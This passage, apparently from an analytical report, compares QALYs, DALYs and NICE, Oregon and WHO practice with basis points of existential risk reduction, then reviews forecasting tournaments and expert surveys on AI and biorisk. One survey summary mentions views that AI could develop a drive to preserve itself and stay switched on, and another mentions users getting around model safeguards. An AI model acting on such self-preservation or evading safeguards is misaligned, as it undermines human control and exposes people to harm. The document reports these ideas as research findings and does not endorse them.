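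The 2010 revision dropped both adjustments, which Chen and colleagues say were hard to calculate and sometimes hard to justify. Anand and Reddy think the change was a response to criticism, above all from Anand and Hanson, who had called the implications of both adjustments unacceptable in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997). Anand co-wrote both papers, so this account may not be impartial. The change also fits the decision to measure only lost health, because the support adults give to children and old people is not part of the adults' own health.

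Anand and Hanson asked why the value of a year should depend on a person's age but not on their occupation or income. If years of working age count for more because other people depend on working adults, a surgeon's year should presumably count for more than a poet's. They objected to discounting because it helps people alive now at the expense of people in the future.

However, many analysts still discount health when they calculate cost-effectiveness, and international guidelines commonly recommend 3% for both costs and benefits. One reason is that discounting only the costs makes delay always look more cost-effective. At that rate, a $1 million program that starts ten years from now costs about $744,000 in today's terms, while the health it produces keeps its full value.

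Another of the original reasons for discounting is more relevant to existential risk. Eradicating a disease benefits every later generation, so without discounting it could take priority over all of today's health needs. Preventing extinction raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the population stayed at 8 billion for the next million years, the total would be 8 million billion life years. At a 3% discount rate, the same population lasting forever would be worth only about 267 billion life years, close to the 247 billion that Lewis calculated by ignoring future generations. A health economist who discounts at the usual rate would therefore value existential risk reduction much as Clara does.

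A basis point contains no discount rate, but its time horizon also weights catastrophes by when they happen, though more crudely. A figure for risk before 2100 gives full weight to a catastrophe in 2099 and none to one in 2101. The unit has no equivalent of age weights because it does not count individual people.

### Equal value and the disability objection

By convention, a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, rich or poor. Ten QALYs for one patient are worth as much as a tenth of a QALY for each of 100 patients. The DALY has similar rules. *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, describes them as egalitarian because everyone in the same state of health gets the same disability weight, regardless of race, occupation or social class.

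Treating everyone's health alike can still lead to unfair decisions. Anand and Hanson argue that measuring the burden of disease and deciding how to spend money require different information, and that minimizing total DALYs is inequitable. Two blind people have the same disability weight, for instance, but the one who cannot afford help may have the stronger claim on public money. Some health economists now give extra weight to gains for severely ill people, or report separately how a program affects different groups.

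The disability objection is that counting every QALY equally can put disabled people at a disadvantage. Suppose two patients need the same operation, which would give each 10 more years of life. One would live those years in full health, while the other uses a wheelchair and has a health weight of 0.6. Saving the first patient gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 6, so a QALY-maximizing hospital that could treat only one of them would choose the first, even if the second enjoys life just as much.

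Defenders reply that a weight describes a state of health, not the worth of a person. Chen and colleagues are right that a disability weight of 0.92 does not mean someone is "92% dead", but the hospital would still save the first patient.

A better reply is that the low weight also makes treatment for the disability valuable. Curing the second patient would gain 4 QALYs over 10 years. If life in a wheelchair had a weight of 1, the objection would no longer apply, but the cure would have no measured benefit.

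Whether DALYs avoid this problem depends on how much of a patient's later life the analyst includes. DALYs count each year of life lost as a healthy year. Anand and Reddy consider a wheelchair user with a disability weight of one half who dies of tuberculosis at 40 and would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The death counts as 40 DALYs, as it would for anyone else. If treatment saves this person and the analyst also counts their disability for the rest of their life, that adds 20 DALYs. The treatment then averts only 20 DALYs, compared with 40 for someone without a disability.

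The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that evaluates medical treatments, developed the "equal value of life years gained" as a supplement to the QALY. It gives a weight of 0.851, the average for the American population, to every year of life that a treatment adds. Under this measure, both patients in the hospital example would gain 8.51 units from the operation.

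This answers the objection about extending life, but it ignores how healthy patients are during the added years. Suppose one drug gives patients 10 extra years with a health weight of 0.5, and another gives the same patients 10 extra years with a weight of 0.8. Both score 8.51, although any of the patients would choose the second. The institute also reports QALYs, which show the difference.

Ordinary basis points have the same strength and weakness. They count every survival equally, so nobody has to decide whose future is more worth saving, but a better future gets no extra weight. Value-weighted basis points are closer to QALYs, and anyone who uses them has to accept that saving a worse future counts for less.

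### A probability without a value

A QALY measures how good an outcome is, but a basis point measures only probability. Suppose a vaccine lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for a child who would live 70 more healthy years if they survived. A health economist would multiply the two numbers and report a gain of 0.007 QALYs, whereas a basis point corresponds only to the 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk.

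Leaving out the second number lets Asha and Ben use the same unit while disagreeing about the value of the future. With QALYs, people who disagree about how bad blindness is will calculate different benefits from the same operation, even if they agree on what it does.

A basis point of existential risk reduction cannot be compared with a malaria net until someone estimates its value in life years or DALYs. One basis point is worth about 25 million life years on Lewis's assumptions and about 120 million DALYs on Duffy's.

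## Measurement error and official use of QALYs and DALYs

Researchers get different estimates of the health weight for the same illness when they change the question, the respondents or the description of the illness. Even so, health agencies have for more than two decades used QALYs to decide what to buy.

### How much health weights vary

A standard gamble and a time trade-off should give an illness the same weight, but people tend to give higher weights in the gamble. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, combined 27 studies in which people valued the same imaginary illness by more than one method, and compared both methods with a simple rating scale. Time trade-offs gave about the same weights as ratings across 19 studies, while standard gambles gave higher weights across 15 studies, by 0.23 standard deviations of the difference between the two answers.

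Doctor and colleagues blame the way people handle gambles. Most people hate to risk the health they have, and they treat a small chance of death as if it were larger. In a common formula for the second bias, someone offered a probability p of full health behaves as if it were

p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The formula lowers a weight of 0.8 to 0.61, so ten years with the illness would count as 6.1 QALYs instead of 8. When Doctor and colleagues corrected for both biases and for the framing of the question, the gap between weights from gambles and weights from ratings disappeared. That supports the correction but doesn't prove the corrected weights are right, because people also rate an illness differently depending on which others are on the list.

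The weight people give a health state also depends on how long they imagine it lasting. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked members of the British public to value three states of osteoarthritis, first over 10 years and then over the rest of their own expected lives. Weights tended to be lower over the longer period, although QALY calculations assume that a state's weight doesn't change with its duration.

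Patients and the public give fairly similar weights to health states when both judge a written description. *Mind the gap* (Peeters 2011) reports a meta-analysis of 30 studies, in which patients' weights averaged 0.05 higher than the public's in time trade-offs and did not clearly differ in standard gambles. But in the three time trade-off studies where patients valued their own health, the gap was 0.24, or 2.4 QALYs over ten years.

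Even the direction of the smaller gap is uncertain. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which patients gave lower weights than the public in time trade-offs. Single studies can exaggerate the disagreement. In *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States*, the British public gave progressive cancer a weight of 0.30, while patients in another study scored 0.56, but those patients filled in the EQ-5D questionnaire instead of making trade-offs, and all had responded well to chemotherapy.

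The biggest changes in DALY weights came from changes in method and wording. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 in the original Global Burden of Disease study and 0.195 in the 2010 revision, which was based on asking the public who was healthier. For the 2013 round, Joshua Salomon and colleagues rewrote some of the descriptions and ran new surveys in Europe. The weight for blindness barely changed, to 0.187, but the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215, and the weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296.

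Suppose one town has 200 blind people and another has 1,000 people who are completely deaf. With the 2010 disability weights, blindness accounts for 39 DALYs a year in the first town and deafness for 33 in the second. With the 2013 weights, blindness accounts for 37 and deafness for 215. The surveys behind the 2010 weights were reliable in the sense that respondents in different countries mostly agreed about which conditions were worse, but the descriptions they were given left out a lot of what deafness does to people.

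### Which errors change a ranking

Suppose an eczema drug raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years, and a migraine drug raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 for ten years. A cancer drug gives a patient three extra years with a weight of 0.65. The drugs cost the same. The table shows the QALYs each drug would appear to gain.

| Error in the weights | Eczema drug | Migraine drug | Cancer drug |
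|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.95 |
| Every gain is overstated by a fifth | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.34 |
| Every illness has a weight 0.05 too high | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Every illness is a quarter closer to full health | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| Untreated migraine has a weight 0.15 too low | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.95 |

As with basis points, overstating every gain by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. Adding 0.05 to the weight of every illness doesn't change the gains from the eczema and migraine drugs either, because it raises the weights before and after treatment equally. But it increases the gain from the cancer drug, because the alternative to the three years that drug adds is death, whose weight stays at 0. The cancer drug therefore moves into first place.

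Moving all the weights proportionally closer to 1 has a similar effect. It shrinks all gains from better health by the same proportion, so the eczema drug still ranks above the migraine drug, but extra years of life count for more. A mistake about a single illness is the hardest to guard against because it can put that illness almost anywhere in the ranking.

### England's dispute over the EQ-5D

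The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. It prefers QALY weights based on the EQ-5D, a patient questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers to each question. The EQ-5D-5L, introduced in 2009, offers five and detects smaller differences in health.

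A "value set" is the algorithm that turns the answers into a weight. Researchers published one for England in 2018. An independent research unit checked it and objected to both the data and the statistical model. According to NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, the researchers rejected the criticisms. NICE kept using the older questionnaire's weights, which came from interviews in 1993.

In October 2019, NICE and the government agreed to a new study, which they expected to finish by mid-2021. It came out in 2026. This time a separate team reviewed the plan, inspected the data at set points during collection and checked the model for errors (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). NICE confirmed on August 27, 2026 that it would adopt the new weights, according to Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical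 Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body.

The new weights resemble the squeezed ones in the table. The old value set subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an "extreme" problem, and nearly all such states ended up below 0.5. The new set puts most illnesses closer to full health and moves the worst ones most. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the models behind 39 past NICE decisions, changing only the weights to the new ones.

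| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other, extends life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other, does not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Changes this large can reverse a ranking. If a cancer drug costs £30,000 per QALY on the old weights and a skin drug costs £20,000, applying the median change in each group lowers the cancer drug's cost per QALY to about £26,400 and raises the skin drug's to about £31,800.

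Some of the change is probably not error, since the new methods are better and the public's priorities may have shifted since 1993. But Biz and colleagues also found pairs of health states whose ranking reverses between the two value sets, so moving from one state to the other can be an improvement under one set and a decline under the other. NICE had used the old set for years without knowing how much its decisions depended on it.

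The change is most likely to harm people with migraine, eczema, sleep apnea and other conditions that make life worse without shortening it. NICE accepts that it could harm some people with chronic and disabling conditions, and plans to point its committees to the flexibility they already have. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organization, notes that NICE had recently lowered the priority of end-of-life treatments, but that the new weights could make end-of-life cancer drugs look like better value again.

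### What keeps the unit usable

NICE can use weights this uncertain because it can observe much of the rest of the calculation. In most of the models that Biz and colleagues reran, patients in the main clinical trial had filled in a questionnaire. If patients on the drug report less pain than patients on a placebo, the committee knows that something improved, even if it is unsure how many QALYs the improvement is worth. But nearly all the models concerned chronic conditions and ran for at least ten years, in one case 80, far longer than a trial can follow patients.

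NICE also makes companies calculate in the same way. Its manual sets out a "reference case", a standard analysis that every submission must contain, with rules on which costs to count, how to discount them and where the weights should come from. This stops a company from choosing the method most favourable to its drug. If the standard gamble gives higher weights than the time trade-off, for instance, it would be unfair to compare a drug measured by one with a drug measured by the other. Using the same method for both drugs avoids that problem.

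Companies have to submit a working model, and an outside academic group scrutinizes it before the committee decides which assumptions to accept. Biz and colleagues could test the new weights only because they had access to those models, so they could change one input and see how the result changed.

People who estimate existential risk reduction in basis points could copy most of these practices. Funders could publish a reference case that fixes the event, the period and the treatment of other risks, and they could pay outsiders to check each model. But they have no equivalent of a clinical trial, so they would have no outcome data to show that an evaluator was wrong about how much a safety technique reduces the chance of catastrophe.

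### What England pays for a QALY

For most of its history, NICE judged standard treatments against a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The range came from deliberation in NICE's early years, when nobody had measured what the health service gave up to pay for a new drug (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026, *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*).

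In *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) estimated how much extra NHS spending it takes to gain one QALY. Local health bodies in England spent different amounts on 23 groups of diseases, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how deaths changed with spending. They then converted the deaths into QALYs. Their best estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with an 89% chance that the true figure was below £20,000.

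At that price, £10 million buys 773 QALYs from existing services. If NICE approves a drug at £30,000 per QALY and the NHS takes £10 million from those services to pay for it, patients who get the drug gain about 333 QALYs and other patients lose 773.

OHE (2015) argued that a shortage of data had forced Claxton and colleagues to base their estimate on many strong assumptions. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues answer by citing three later studies that also put the cost well below NICE's range. This is somewhat reassuring, but Claxton is an author of all three. Still, £30,000 would be right only if the estimate were less than half the true cost, and Claxton and colleagues thought it was more likely to be too high than too low.

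The government uses other prices for a QALY elsewhere. The health department uses £15,000 in its own impact assessments, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. The Treasury uses £70,000, a figure the drug industry cites in ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. These figures needn't conflict, because £15,000 is roughly what it costs the health service to produce a QALY, while £70,000 is meant to reflect what a QALY is worth to the public. If both are right, the health budget is too small, but a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY is still a bad use of the existing budget.

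NICE has never applied a single price per QALY to all treatments. It used to accept higher prices for treatments at the end of life. Since 2022 it has instead multiplied the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. The larger multiplier raises a limit of £30,000 per QALY to £51,000 per unweighted QALY. For very rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because, NICE says, companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients.

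The standard range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 on April 1, 2026. The government had confirmed the increase in December 2025. Health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in *Prescription Drugs* that it was part of a trade deal with the United States. In return, Britain got tariff-free access for its drug exports for at least three years. *Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025) describes new rules, in force since March 2026, that let ministers set the standard threshold.

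NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. The ABPI estimated in November 2026 that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). A full accounting would also subtract the losses to patients whose services lose money. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate by Claxton and a colleague that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. The QALY figure seems high even by Claxton's standards, since £1 billion at £12,936 per QALY would displace only about 77,000.

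One argument for letting ministers set the threshold, made in OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, is that it should reflect what society wants, including investment and economic growth, and that elected politicians are well placed to judge this. But the paper also questions whether the new numbers were based on any evidence. The best available evidence supported a change in the opposite direction.

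For some patients, the new weights will raise a treatment's cost per QALY by more than the threshold rises. A migraine drug that cost £22,000 per QALY used to fall near the bottom of NICE's range. If its cost per QALY rises by the median of 59%, it will be about £35,000, at the top of the new range.

### Oregon and American law

Oregon tried to use a similar unit before NICE existed. The state wanted to offer Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost and expected benefit, using health weights from a telephone survey of Oregonians.

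The results horrified people. David Hadorn, a physician who studied the list, found that capping a tooth ranked next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal without treatment. The cap cost $38 and was estimated to raise a patient's health weight by 0.08 for 4 years. The surgery cost about $4,000 and was estimated to raise it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both treatments therefore cost nearly $120 per QALY.

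Some of the commission's data were poor, but better data might not have fixed the list. Even if the figures were right, and $4,000 spent on 105 tooth caps would produce as many QALYs as one operation, most people would still save the woman. The commission gave up on ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness. It sorted them into broad categories, with treatments that prevent death near the top, and adjusted the order by hand.

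The federal government rejected Oregon's plan in 1992, partly because the survey ratings might discriminate against disabled people. Oregon removed the ratings, won approval in 1993 and started the program the next year. The state kept a ranked list of treatments and a cutoff below which it would not pay, but it no longer ranked treatments by cost per QALY.

Congress addressed the disability objection in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created an institute to fund research comparing treatments and barred it from using a price per QALY as a threshold for what is cost-effective or recommended. The act also barred Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it prohibited Medicare from using research in ways that treat extending the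 life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

A federal rule in 2024 went further and barred organizations that receive federal health funding from denying care on the basis of measures that discount extra years of life because of disability. The House of Representatives voted the same year to extend the QALY ban to all federal health programs, but the bill did not pass the Senate. None of these restrictions stops researchers from calculating QALYs or private groups from publishing them.

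### Germany and the WHO

Germany also has a national agency that evaluates drugs, IQWiG, but it has refused to set one price per QALY. In the late 2000s, it proposed comparing treatments only within a disease, so a diabetes drug would never be compared with a cancer drug. For each disease, it would plot the costs and benefits of existing treatments and check whether a new one offered similar value.

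Since 2011, Germany has set the prices of new drugs mostly through negotiation. A committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers grades how much a new drug improves on the standard treatment, from a major added benefit to none, and insurers use the grade when they negotiate the price. This avoids the disability objection and the arguments over health weights, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the money would do more good for patients with a different disease.

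The World Health Organization (WHO) took the opposite approach but later changed its position. In 2001, a WHO commission suggested judging treatments by national income per person. WHO economists turned this into a rule: a treatment was "very cost-effective" if averting a DALY cost less than one year's income per person, and "cost-effective" if it cost less than three times that amount. The rule needed no local research, and hundreds of studies in poor countries used it.

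The rule had little to do with what those countries could afford. Suppose income is $1,000 per person and the health ministry's existing programs avert a DALY for $200. A new treatment at $2,000 per DALY passes the test, but each DALY it averts takes money that would have averted ten through existing programs. In 2016 Beth Woods and colleagues estimated that the right threshold for Malawi was between $3 and $116, at most about half of the country's income per person. The University of York's *Health Opportunity Costs* lists further estimates for low- and middle-income countries. Also in 2016, WHO staff wrote that countries should not use the rule on its own to decide what to fund.

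### Lessons for a unit of risk

England's experience suggests that a unit catches on when an agency with a budget requires applicants to use it. NICE could tell companies how to calculate QALYs because they wanted to sell to the NHS. But Germany had an agency, a budget and detailed rules, and still chose another method. Oregon had all three and retreated. The DALY spread through research and global health statistics without such an agency. The WHO's income rule shows the risk of this, because people cited the rule widely and nobody who used it had to face the trade-offs. An agency with detailed rules seems nearly necessary for a unit to determine spending, but it is far from sufficient. For basis points, one large funder that required estimates in a standard form would probably do more to promote their use than many small donors who each made their own estimates.

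Both England and the WHO set a cost-effectiveness threshold by convention long before anyone estimated what it should be. After estimates appeared, the WHO dropped its rule, but England raised its range despite a decade of evidence that it was already too high. Once companies and patients relied on the number, it was easier to raise than to cut. A funder who picks a round price per basis point of existential risk reduction as a placeholder should expect people to plan around it.

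Oregon is the exception because it never needed to set a price for a unit of health. It ranked treatments and paid for them from the top of the list until the money ran out. A funder who only wants to rank safety projects could do the same and put off deciding what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, though Oregon's ranking of tooth caps is a reason to be cautious about trusting the order.

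Objections to the QALY have mostly led to exceptions or bans. NICE added multipliers and higher limits, Congress prohibited thresholds, and Oregon deleted its survey ratings. Some objections have instead led to changes in the measure, as when age weights and discounting were removed from the DALY, or to a new measure, the equal value of life years gained. People who only publish numbers seem more willing to change the unit than agencies that have already used it to make decisions.

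If basis points follow the same path, a funder who worries about permanent dictatorships or astronomical suffering is more likely to add a multiplier for projects that prevent them than to switch to value-weighted basis points. That would work as long as the funder published the multiplier. NICE's multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 are also value judgments, but because they are published, anyone can work out what the result would have been without them.

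## What surveys and forecasting studies show about estimating small risk changes

Suppose an evaluator says that a project will cut existential risk from 10.01% to 10.00%. To check this by outcomes alone, a statistician would need a large collection of separate worlds that had all run the project, and would count how many ended in catastrophe. The number of worlds needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

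where p is the risk and d is the difference to detect. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.0001, n is about 70 million. Even that assumes the statistician already knows the risk without the project. Measuring both risks would take about 140 million worlds with the project and another 140 million without it.

Howard's figure for road accidents was based on a sample of nearly 200 million Americans who faced the danger, but there is only one world from which to estimate existential risk.

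A good track record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate risk changes of a few basis points. Someone who has forecast 1,000 separate events at 10% can check whether about 10% of them happened, but chance alone could move the result by 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points. Every basis-point figure for existential risk therefore rests on judgment, or on a model whose inputs are judgments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find.

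### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock helped run the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two) and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. Because the long-range questions won't be settled until 2100, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

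The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. A project that removed a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI would therefore reduce extinction risk by 3 basis points on the typical AI expert's estimate and by 0.38 basis points on the typical superforecaster's.

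Medians hide most of the disagreement. Some superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and among the rest the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The question also counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors, which left out other existential risks such as permanent dictatorships.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no result would arrive in time to embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

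More ordinary explanations are also possible. Participants discussed the questions in written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. And 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been unusually worried to begin with.

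By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

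Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

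These results are some reason to move toward the experts' view of AI risk, since the superforecasters' low estimates depended partly on an assumption of slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI could replace human labor by 2070. But the experts' median also rose, from 2% to 6%, so most of the disagreement remained when both groups made this assumption.

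The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term risk estimates. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but that could be because superforecasters know how other superforecasters think.

### Percentages and odds

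The way a question is asked can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

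A project that made extinction impossible for the rest of the century would reduce risk by 50,000 microdooms on the first answer, but by only about 0.07 on the answer of 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the examples or the odds format caused the difference in estimates. The examples of lightning and presidential births may have pulled people toward tiny numbers. Percentages may also push people toward larger ones, because most percentages they see in daily life are between 1 and 99.

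An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right, but a shift even a thousandth as large as the public's would matter for a unit this small. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median of 3% is not far from that. This could be a coincidence, or the experts may have been reluctant to depart from the estimates they were shown.

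### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI researchers and engineers about the beliefs behind their views. Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

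The less worried respondents knew less about ideas from AI safety. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But the survey can't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

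The two clusters show why a common unit won't settle many arguments about funding. Someone who thinks people can always switch off a misbehaving AI will give almost no basis points to research on keeping AI under human control, but might give many to work that stops terrorists from using AI. Someone in the other cluster could reverse the order. Their disagreement can therefore change how projects rank, whereas general optimism or pessimism would raise or lower every project's score by the same factor.

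Estimates also depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median risk estimate of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded. This audience was self-selected and not a cross-section of experts. Panels of safety researchers are also self-selected, though less strongly.

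### Asking about the effect of an action

The studies most useful for a common unit ask people to estimate risk both with and without some action. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 dangers from AI over the next five years. They made one set of estimates for business as usual and another for a world where governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

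| Danger | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Unsafe competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval is 950 basis points wide, which is large relative to the unit, and it covers only the uncertainty from which experts happened to take part.

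The estimate for each danger in the table falls by roughly half. The experts may have had good reasons for that, but simply halving their starting numbers would produce the same pattern, and the largest dangers would automatically show the largest reductions in basis points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a larger reduction means that a danger is easier to address or only that its estimate started higher. They deliberately kept the description of the steps short, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and a funder would have to specify which policy the estimate is for.

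The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of more specific actions. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

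The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is a reduction of 85 basis points in epidemic risk, not existential risk, for a single year, and it applies only if AI becomes that helpful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that 1 in 1,000 such epidemics would be an existential catastrophe. The safeguards would then reduce existential risk by 85 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.04 basis points, or about 4 microdooms. If only 1 in 100,000 such epidemics would be existential, the reduction is about 0.04 microdooms. The share of epidemics that would be existential is a separate judgment, and it could easily affect the result more than everything the forecasters estimated. Safeguards on chatbots might also stop mainly amateurs, whose epidemics are probably less likely to end civilization than those of a state weapons program.

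Subtracting one group median from another can mislead as well. Suppose three experts think the safeguards would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, from 2% to 1.9%, and from 3% to 0.5%. The median falls from 2% without the safeguards to 0.9% with them, a drop of 110 basis points, but two of the three experts expect a drop of only 10 basis points. A study meant to estimate an action's effect should report the difference between each person's two estimates.

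Some evidence also suggests that people don't update in line with their conditional forecasts. The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a lab troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, the risk for 2028 should have been about five times their baseline.

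Yet a later panel of 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The event they forecast was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The panel contained different people and more superforecasters, who may have been more skeptical of the test. But superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first study, so the mix of participants probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

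An experiment tested part of the second panel's reasoning, which is rarely possible. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete lab tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with the panel's predictions.

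| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the lab work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell by 10 basis points, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

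This is about as well as a forecasting study can do on such a question, because a trial tested one step on the way to a disaster, most forecasters had been wrong about that step, and some changed their minds. But the middle half of the original estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Distinguishing success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% with the usual reliability would take about 4,400 people in each group, even though that difference is 140 basis points. The models the trial tested are also now more than a year old.

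### Comparing projects directly

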